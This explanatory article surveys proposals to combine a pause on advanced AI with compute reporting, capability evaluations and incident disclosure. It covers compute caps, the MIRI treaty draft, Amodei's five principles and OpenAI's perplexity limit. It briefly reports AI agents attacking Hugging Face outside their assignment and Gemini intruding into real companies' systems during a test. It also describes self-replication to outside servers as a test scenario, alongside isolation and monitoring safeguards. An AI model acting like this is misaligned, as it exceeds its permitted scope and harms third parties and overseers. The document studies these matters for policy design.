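# Combining a pause on advanced AI development with compute reporting, evaluations and incident disclosure

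## Pauses, reporting duties and the dispute over combining them

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and legislators have argued over whether to halt development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, at least temporarily. A less prominent debate concerns milder requirements that developers report their largest training projects to an authority, test their models for dangerous abilities and disclose accidents. Many people want both a halt and these requirements, but it is less clear whether the two can work in one policy. The possibility of a halt gives developers a reason to report less honestly, and a working reporting system may make a halt look unnecessary. No government has yet combined a binding halt with these requirements, so much of the dispute rests on predictions.

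### The terms

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its output fits a huge body of text or other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins.

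A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is.

A pause is a halt to training AI systems beyond a stated level, either for a set time or until some condition holds, such as six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4. A ban has no planned end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, proposes both. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), from the progressive outlet Common Dreams.

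A conditional pause begins only when a model reaches a stated level of danger, and ends when the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate. For example, a company might promise to stop training if its model can copy itself onto outside servers, and to resume once the company can reliably block the copying.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did much to popularise the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He later proposed one form of pacing, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use its latest model to train the next, as The Business Times reported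 in *‘Beyond our control’*.

People have often misunderstood each other because they did not make such distinctions. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used "slowing down" to cover slower progress in general, a shift of effort towards safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until researchers are strongly confident that they are safe. After a 2023 debate on pausing among people worried about AI, the policy researcher David Manheim wrote that his biggest surprise was how misleading the terms had been, with many opponents attacking something that supporters had not proposed. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post summarizing the debate.

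The narrower measures are compute reporting, evaluation commitments and incident disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made compute reporting a duty for developers, who had to tell the government about models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, about three hundred times the figure for GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An evaluation commitment is a promise to test a model, for instance by asking it to break into a computer, and to let the result bear on whether work continues. Incident disclosure means telling an authority or the public about a harmful or dangerous event. Google did this in September 2026, when, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google added that the model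 stopped each intrusion when it recognised that the systems were real, and that the company did not regard the events as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google was assessing its own incident, which is a weakness of any disclosure that no outsider checks.

### Three ways to combine them

The most cautious combination uses the narrower measures to prepare for a possible pause. A government first learns who is training what and builds a staff who can interpret test results, and only then decides whether to stop anything. In June 2026, Amodei described this strategy as one from years when most policymakers would accept little else. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had pressed for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs, partly to make a fast reaction possible later. Amodei added that these steps were not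 enough.

People disagree about how much preparation a government needs before it can act. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, holds that the US government could require American companies to pace their work now with little preparation, though more would make the pacing more effective and less costly. A reader of its blog objected that no existing law gives the government that power. If the reader is right, the government would also need to obtain legal authority, which may take longer than developing any technical capacity.

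In a tighter combination, the narrower measures supply the trigger, a finding that starts a pause under a rule agreed beforehand. Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten gives a reason for this. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so a limited pause is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. If the pause starts too early, researchers spend it on models from which they can learn little. Nobody knows when dangerous AI is near, but evaluations, a report of an unusually large training run or a disclosed accident could give a sign of it.

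Events in 2026 nearly fit this pattern. An incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their assignment, helped convince Amodei to call for pacing. He was also convinced by the growing use of AI to build its successors. But no rule agreed beforehand had attached a consequence to the incident, so other executives were free to interpret it differently, and some drew a different lesson from it.

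The narrower measures can also help monitor a pause already in force. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that, in a successful pause, governments would forbid training above some level of compute, track high-performance chips to catch domestic violators, and deny such chips to countries that did not join. Compute reports would then show where the chips were and how they were being used. Evaluations would check that the systems still permitted were as weak as their developers claimed. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He proposed them for pacing AI development, but they could equally well notice a forbidden training run.

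One policy could use all of these measures at different times. Suppose a law requires developers to register every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer registers one, and an outside team tests the model partway through and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. Training stops. For the next five months the developer reports what its chips are doing, and it resumes training when the team can no longer get the model to carry out such an attack. Medicines are already regulated somewhat like this, except that the halt comes first, since a company may not sell a drug until trials have shown it to be safe. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants AI to be regulated the way medicines are. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, describes drug approval as a strict ban on medicines that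 have not yet passed clinical trials and independent review. On this view a testing duty and a halt are parts of a single rule, and the question of whether they undermine each other hardly arises unless the tests are easy to pass.

### Four ways the combination could fail

Substitution occurs when a weaker measure satisfies the demand for a stronger one. For example, legislators pass a reporting law, voters conclude that the problem has been dealt with, and no pause follows. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a version of this worry about Amodei's legislative ideas. They argued that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one by one could end in "safety-washing". Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their forecast concerns a law that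 has not been passed, and it depends on the tests being poor and the public believing they are good.

Developers have little reason to hide an alarming test result if they lose nothing by reporting it, but a strong reason if it could halt a project worth billions. They seldom need to lie outright, since they can choose an easy test or write a report that meets the letter of the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He alleges that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's AI law and another that it treats as the real one. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that illegal laboratories would operate inside the pausing countries using hardware located elsewhere.

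A pause can fail because nobody expects it to happen. Developers then keep training towards the limit because they expect no punishment for crossing it, and their rivals see no reason to hold back. By 2023, some leading laboratories had said they would pause when the time was right, with what Alexander called "varying levels of believability". In November 2026, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complained that Anthropic's lobbying contradicts its essays. He wrote that the company had supported exactly one federal bill, which contained none of the sensible measures its chief executive describes.

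A pause can also erode slowly, as fixed rules about which work is permitted go out of date. Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year (an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic), then after three years a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP allows models that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the outset. Belrose expected developers to speed this up by building models that fall below the legal definition of "frontier" on a technicality. Cheaper chips also weaken the pause, because training then spreads to places that no one inspects. A regulator can lower the cap, but each revision reopens the political fight.

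### Three public letters

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its thousands of signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also asked for new regulatory authorities, and for oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The best-known call for a pause therefore also included something close to the narrower measures. Public debate focused on the six-month pause, and no leading laboratory announced one in response.

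According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of them had signed the letter. Companies probably needed that long to prepare their next large run anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities might leap when the pause ended, a problem known as compute overhang. The careful companies were the most likely to comply, and they would lose ground to the rest. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares trying to learn about those dangers from the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

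The Future of Life Institute also organized the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing so. Because those conditions could be met, the "prohibition" is a pause in the sense used here. Some signatories would be content if it were never lifted, and commentators on Tegmark's essay disagreed about how much that matters. One argued that "never" and "not until it is safe" imply the same actions for the foreseeable future, since a later government can always lift a ban.

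Tegmark offered the statement to the heads of all the American frontier companies, and none signed. He had deliberately left its terms loose because he expected experts to settle the wording of a law once the political will existed. An OpenAI employee objected to this looseness, writing that no agreed definition separates work on superintelligence from work on AI in general, and that a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy. Another commenter answered that the statement did not mention laws, and pointed to the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists had kept without a law.

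A July 2026 letter was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which referred to speed instead of stopping. Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay and used its title to name his own goal.

### Who wanted what in December 2026

Three organisations advocate a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute stands by the prohibition in its statement. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to pause training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A sceptic in the discussion of Tegmark's essay complained that Yudkowsky leaves readers to work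 out the details of his treaty, and would have taken it more seriously had it resembled the New START arms treaty or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Both agreements relied on declarations and inspections, so the sceptic was in effect asking for a halt with reporting duties.

Amodei (2026) argues for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. He also wants the government to have the authority to stop the development of a model too powerful to contain, so in the terms used here he rejects a general pause and accepts a conditional one. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would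 favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, including China. The answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals and how much is about pausing itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have moved somewhat in the same direction, writing on 30 November that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, reject both pausing and pacing. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the warnings exaggerated. Huang told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product. His view has at least hardened since August, when he said that laboratories should pace themselves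 if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

Some opponents of a government slowdown do not object to companies slowing down on their own. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. The administration has also accepted voluntary outside checks. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent auditors. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that Trump still maintains that nobody can put a brake on AI development, and that the companies have promised to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

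## Setting the line between what is stopped and what is only reported

A policy that stops some AI work and only requires reports on the rest needs a line that developers can apply to a particular project. Governments could limit the compute in a training run, the capability of the finished model, the use of new models to build their successors, or the share of compute that a company uses for capability research. These options differ most in how early anyone can tell whether a project would be stopped.

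### Four kinds of line

A compute cap is the easiest limit to apply in advance, because the developer knows the figure before training and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and how long they will run. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and regulators have to decide what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether to include only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, or also post-training, which adapts it to instructions and tasks, and even the compute it uses in service. A developer that uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^23 for post-training would comply with a cap of 10^24 if only pre-training counts, but would exceed it by 20% if post-training counts too.

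A capability threshold stops work on any model that can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks. The developer's staff, a government agency or a licensed firm can test for this, but they need a model to test. Before training begins, they can only forecast the result from smaller or earlier models. If the forecast is wrong or the tests miss something, the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone finds out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to stop early, because once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control the use of chips to run models as well as to train them, which requires more invasive inspection.

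A government could instead restrict one activity, as Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do. A developer would know before starting its next training run whether the wait was over. Defining what counts as building the next model is harder, because code that speeds up training also speeds up safety experiments, and a company could describe the same job either way. The evidence of compliance is in the company's own records of which models ran which jobs, so someone with access to them would have to check.

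A limit on the share of compute used for capability research also requires someone to label every experiment as capability work or safety work. With those labels, an auditor can compare the budget a company set before training with the compute it used. The limit also weakens as a company's compute grows. If a company cuts capability research from 80% of its compute to 40% while its total compute doubles, it does as much capability research as before. An absolute limit would avoid this, but it would become less effective as methods improved.

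### The three tiers of the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors at MIRI drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require the coalition's approval and are monitored. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require neither approval nor monitoring.

The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. GPT-3, at roughly 3 × 10^23, would fall in the monitored tier. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but a developer could not train a replacement for DeepSeek-R1 by the same methods.

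Scher and colleagues chose such a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think a cap set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They describe their numbers as best guesses, which the parties could change during negotiations or afterwards. The governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, partly so that it could make changes quickly.

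The middle tier is stricter than a reporting duty because the coalition can refuse approval. Inspectors would check that these medium-sized runs use only approved methods, and would treat a novel algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. A developer might try to avoid the cap by post-training a powerful model that predates the agreement, using just under 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore caps post-training separately at 10^23 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements.

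A further rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the sixteen need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. So the owner of a small private cluster could fairly easily enter the monitored tier without permission, but would need years to break the cap.

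### Reporting thresholds in current law

Existing laws put their thresholds much higher. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 FLOP. All three laws require developers to report serious incidents, but none stops training at any level of compute.

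Proposals for a cap vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight published proposals for international agreements. The four that specify thresholds are the MIRI draft, a 2025 plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and proposals by Andrea Miotti and by Anthony Aguirre.

| Law or proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) |
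|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none specified |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| EU AI Act | no cap | 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | no cap | 10^26 |
| New York RAISE Act | no cap | 10^26 |

If a government adopted the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP and kept California's reporting threshold of 10^26, a developer could exceed the cap by training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the limit, without having to report it. The authority would hear only from developers that had exceeded the cap a hundredfold and were willing to admit it. Because a reporting threshold above the cap would miss most breaches, a government that combines the two rules has to set the threshold below the cap.

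A developer that is breaking the cap is unlikely to report it. The lower reporting threshold helps because it makes concealing a training run an offence in itself. An inspector who finds an undeclared run only has to show that it passed 10^22 FLOP, which is much easier than proving that it passed the cap of 10^24. Honest developers also account for their own chips, which leaves fewer for the inspector to investigate.

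All three proposals that specify both a cap and a monitoring threshold set the threshold at a hundredth of the cap. Under a cap of 10^27, a government could use the EU's threshold unchanged, and California's would still give some warning. Neither would help under the MIRI cap. The EU's threshold equals Al Ramiah's cap, so a report would arrive just as the developer broke the rule, unless the developer had given notice beforehand.

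Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a facility may compute, which determines how long a government has to react to a violation. Miotti's limit is 10^19 operations a second, at which a facility needs more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is 10^20, at which it needs nearly four months.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap stays where it is while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If methods become g times more efficient each year, a model that needs C FLOP today fits under a cap of L FLOP after t years, where

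t = ln(C/L) / ln(g).

A model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today is at 500 times the MIRI cap. Barnett (2026) cites efficiency gains of between 3 and 60 times a year. The model would fit under the cap after about 5.7 years at the low rate, which is ln(500)/ln(3), and after about 1.5 years at the high rate.

Lowering the cap tenfold gains only about two years at the slower rate and less than seven months at the faster one. The free tier's upper limit is a hundredth of the cap, so after about 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 1.1 at the faster, a developer in that tier, who needs no permission, could match the best model that the cap now permits.

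These figures assume steady progress, but progress has been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. They worry that another such advance would come with little warning. But a cap might slow progress, because researchers could no longer run the large experiments needed to test whether an idea works at scale. So the real time could be shorter or longer than the formula gives.

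A regulator could lower the cap every year to keep up. If the cap had to fall threefold each year, it would go from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 within three years. Scher and his co-authors object that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. If this reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the model in the example would fit under the cap after about 15 years instead of 5.7. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI, but expect them to be fairly broad within it. Specific applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

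To enforce the research ban, governments would have to interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence on a group that Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands of people. They acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but think an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Compute reports would help little with enforcement, because a researcher can often develop an idea on a few chips. The narrower measures would therefore give the least support to the research ban, which is the rule that would do most to preserve the cap.

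### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's framework of November 2026 lists five principles for federal legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It contains no research ban and no figure in FLOP.

Under the first principle, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. These duties would give a regulator notice much earlier than a duty that begins at release.

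Testing and auditing come next. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block the model's release, training or internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the law would set a clear procedure for doing so. The framework therefore attaches the power to stop work to the testing duty, before it addresses pacing. The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators.

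The fourth is the waiting period, which would give human researchers time to study each new model. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and he distinguishes this from using AI to help with development. Safety work would be exempt. If each generation of models depends on the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Amodei concedes that 14 days is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

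Unlike a cap, the waiting period does not weaken as training becomes cheaper, but it depends on a judgement of capability. It applies only to a model that is significantly more powerful than its predecessors, so a developer could avoid it by advancing in small steps. An agency could also extend the wait considerably. Extending it until the developer's safeguards improved would amount to a conditional pause on this one activity.

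The wait would also shorten American companies' lead. Diario TI reports that Amodei puts them at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits would use up about six months of that lead if developers could not fill the time with other useful work and Chinese companies followed no such rule. This may be why he pairs his domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

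The fifth principle is pacing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes two designs that Amodei considers for it. The law could limit the compute that companies devote to expanding capabilities, or it could prohibit training and deploying models that reach a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers capability thresholds but proposes no values for them, and would leave a specialist agency to set them.

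Erosion is a good argument for his preference. If the law forbids training a model that can break into well-defended networks, the rule covers that model whether it took 10^26 FLOP or 10^23. But the agency can't test a model before it exists, so to block training it would have to rely on a forecast, or test the model partway through and stop the rest of the run. If it tested partway through, the rule would take effect only after the developer had spent much of the money, when the pressure to let it finish would be greatest.

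### OpenAI's rising limit

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman suggest a limit on the capability of superintelligence that would rise over time. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want a limit even for systems that behave as intended, because they think a perfectly aligned system could still end up beyond human control. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

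The difficult detail is the measurement. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The company usually reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i).

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

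Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a shared limit until they can better understand and monitor their models, for example by developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) points out that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date.

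If the line is a perplexity score, a developer can watch the score during training and often estimate it beforehand from smaller runs, so it can stop before crossing the limit. The score reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit of 0.70 would catch an efficient developer that a compute cap would miss. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

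Comparing companies is much harder, as Pachocki acknowledges. The score is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. If one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, its total is 200. Another model that predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 200 tokens scores 1.0. That difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to a model at 0.8. Scoring per character would remove this effect, but the choice of test text would still matter. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal codebase, which outsiders cannot use to test a rival's model. A company could also choose a text that is harder to predict in order to stay on the permitted side of the limit.

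The score also omits most of what post-training adds. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although nearly three years separate them. Over that period, almost all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. This is a reason to count post-training compute towards a cap.

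Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach, though it must be above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Successive limits would then have to be closer and closer together, and a small measurement error could hide a dangerous advance. The scale also has no point that corresponds to human intelligence, which is a serious gap in a proposal to limit AI relative to people.

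According to UA.News, OpenAI has not specified what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. His framework and OpenAI's measure could be combined, with an agency setting and enforcing the limit, but the agency would first need a standard test that every company accepted.

### Using compute and capability together

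Regulators can combine compute thresholds with capability tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that may be dangerous. Every developer above a set level of compute would report its plans, and an agency would then use capability tests to decide which projects had to stop. A government could base the filter on figures that developers know before training, without guessing how much compute makes a model dangerous.

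Improvements in training methods weaken a compute threshold less when it serves as a filter than when it serves as a cap. If the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer that needs 10^26 FLOP today could produce the same model next year with about 3.3 × 10^25, and California's law would no longer cover it. But the companies at the frontier generally use more compute each year, so the law would still cover them and would mostly miss developers that are catching up. Under a cap, the most capable developers are those working just below the limit, and they benefit first from any improvement in methods.

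MIRI objects that this arrangement allows a developer to build a dangerous model before anyone tests it. A government could reduce the danger by limiting each new run to a small multiple of the compute used for the last model that passed. If the last model took 10^26 FLOP and the multiple were three, the next could use no more than 3 × 10^26. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size a year later would be equivalent to 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so the multiple would have to account for better methods as well as more chips. The safety of even a small increase would also depend on how reliably the last model had been tested.

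## Using evaluations to start and end a pause

Under a conditional pause, someone has to judge a model at least twice, first to decide whether work must stop and later to decide whether it may resume. Tests produce both false positives and false negatives, which complicates the first decision. The second may be even harder because the developer will have had time to train the model to pass.

### The steps of a conditional pause

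In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company gave the example of the danger that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Testers would break this ability into subtasks, such as renting a server. The company would have to pause when its model could do 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability, and could continue once it had shown that the risk would not arise. With 20 subtasks, each tried ten times, the pause would begin when the model succeeded at least eight times out of ten on 16 of them.

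The trigger is set below full competence because testers may not find the instructions or tools that bring out a model's best performance, and a model still in training may improve before the next test. The gap between the trigger and the danger level is the margin for error. A wider margin lowers the chance of missing a dangerous model but also stops more harmless ones.

The rule then has to define the pause itself, which involves many decisions, as OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", a danger level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and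 error against a score, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

The safeguards included stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of what the models did. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitor raises its most serious alert and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it covers.

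A company can settle such details as it goes along, but a law would have to settle them in advance or give someone the authority to settle them later. Otherwise, a developer facing an expensive pause will dispute whatever the law leaves vague.

### Whether to wait for the trigger

The anonymous researcher preferred a conditional pause to an immediate one partly because it would start later. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study, and people would have more experience using them. The pause might also last longer, because the evidence of danger would be clearer by then and more people would want to stop.

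A conditional pause should also win wider support. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, even if they would oppose halting everything above GPT-4's level. A conditional pause also does not require any company to stop something it already does.

The researcher conceded that an immediate halt is easier to explain and harder to game than a conditional rule. The researcher still did not expect the leading companies to game a conditional rule in the short term, because they seemed to care at least a little about safety. A rule meant to last cannot rely on companies' concern for safety, because developers have an incentive to hide alarming results.

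David Manheim replied that governments could not react in time. Even a bill passed the day after it was proposed might not take effect for months or years, and court challenges could delay it further. International agreements are slower. He noted that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that nuclear arms talks between just two countries take years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty. If governments start this work only after a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model will exist for years before any treaty binds its developer.

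The two disagreed less than this suggests. Manheim had proposed a pause that would start in two years and last until there was a treaty, but he said a conditional pause would be fine too. He thought the remaining warning signs were less than two years away, in which case the researcher's pause might begin before his. He mainly wanted governments to start preparing at once.

Events since then support him on how long governments take. When OpenAI reported its finding about Astra, almost three years after the debate, no law required it to stop anything. But a government can keep most of the researcher's advantages by passing the rule early and having it take effect only when a test result triggers it, though whether that works depends on the test.

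### How errors damage trust in the rule

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for testing and 50 of them are dangerous. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The rule stops 135 models, and 95 of those stops are false alarms. Ten dangerous models pass. Although the test is right about most models of either kind, a stopped model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is

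P = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)),

where s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all models that are dangerous. Here P is 0.04/0.135, or about 30%.

The result depends heavily on b. If only 5 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 96% of stops would be mistakes. A government that adopts the rule early, as Manheim recommends, should expect a similar share of mistaken stops in the first years, when few models are dangerous. Developers and legislators could lose faith in the test before it was most needed.

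False alarms cost developers money and give them a grievance they can document. It is much harder to show that a stop was correct, because nobody sees a disaster that was prevented. To a legislator, the 40 correct stops may therefore look much like the 95 mistaken ones. Developers will ask for a higher trigger, and each harmless model the rule has delayed will help their case.

If the public learns that a harmful model passed the official test, it has reason to doubt the other 864 that passed. Supporters of an unconditional pause will argue that the test only made people feel safe. Since one such failure could outweigh dozens of false alarms, a regulator may prefer a lower trigger. If a lower trigger catches 96% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones, only 2 dangerous models pass instead of 10, but false alarms rise from 95 to 285. That is about 24 more false alarms for each additional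 dangerous model caught.

A rule may still be well worth having even if most of its stops are mistakes. The original example has about 2.4 false alarms for each correct stop, so the stops are worthwhile on average if a correct one prevents more than 2.4 times the harm that a false alarm causes. If the danger is a catastrophe, a correct stop easily prevents that much harm. The rule's defenders would need to explain before the first stop that the rule is worthwhile even though most stops will be mistakes.

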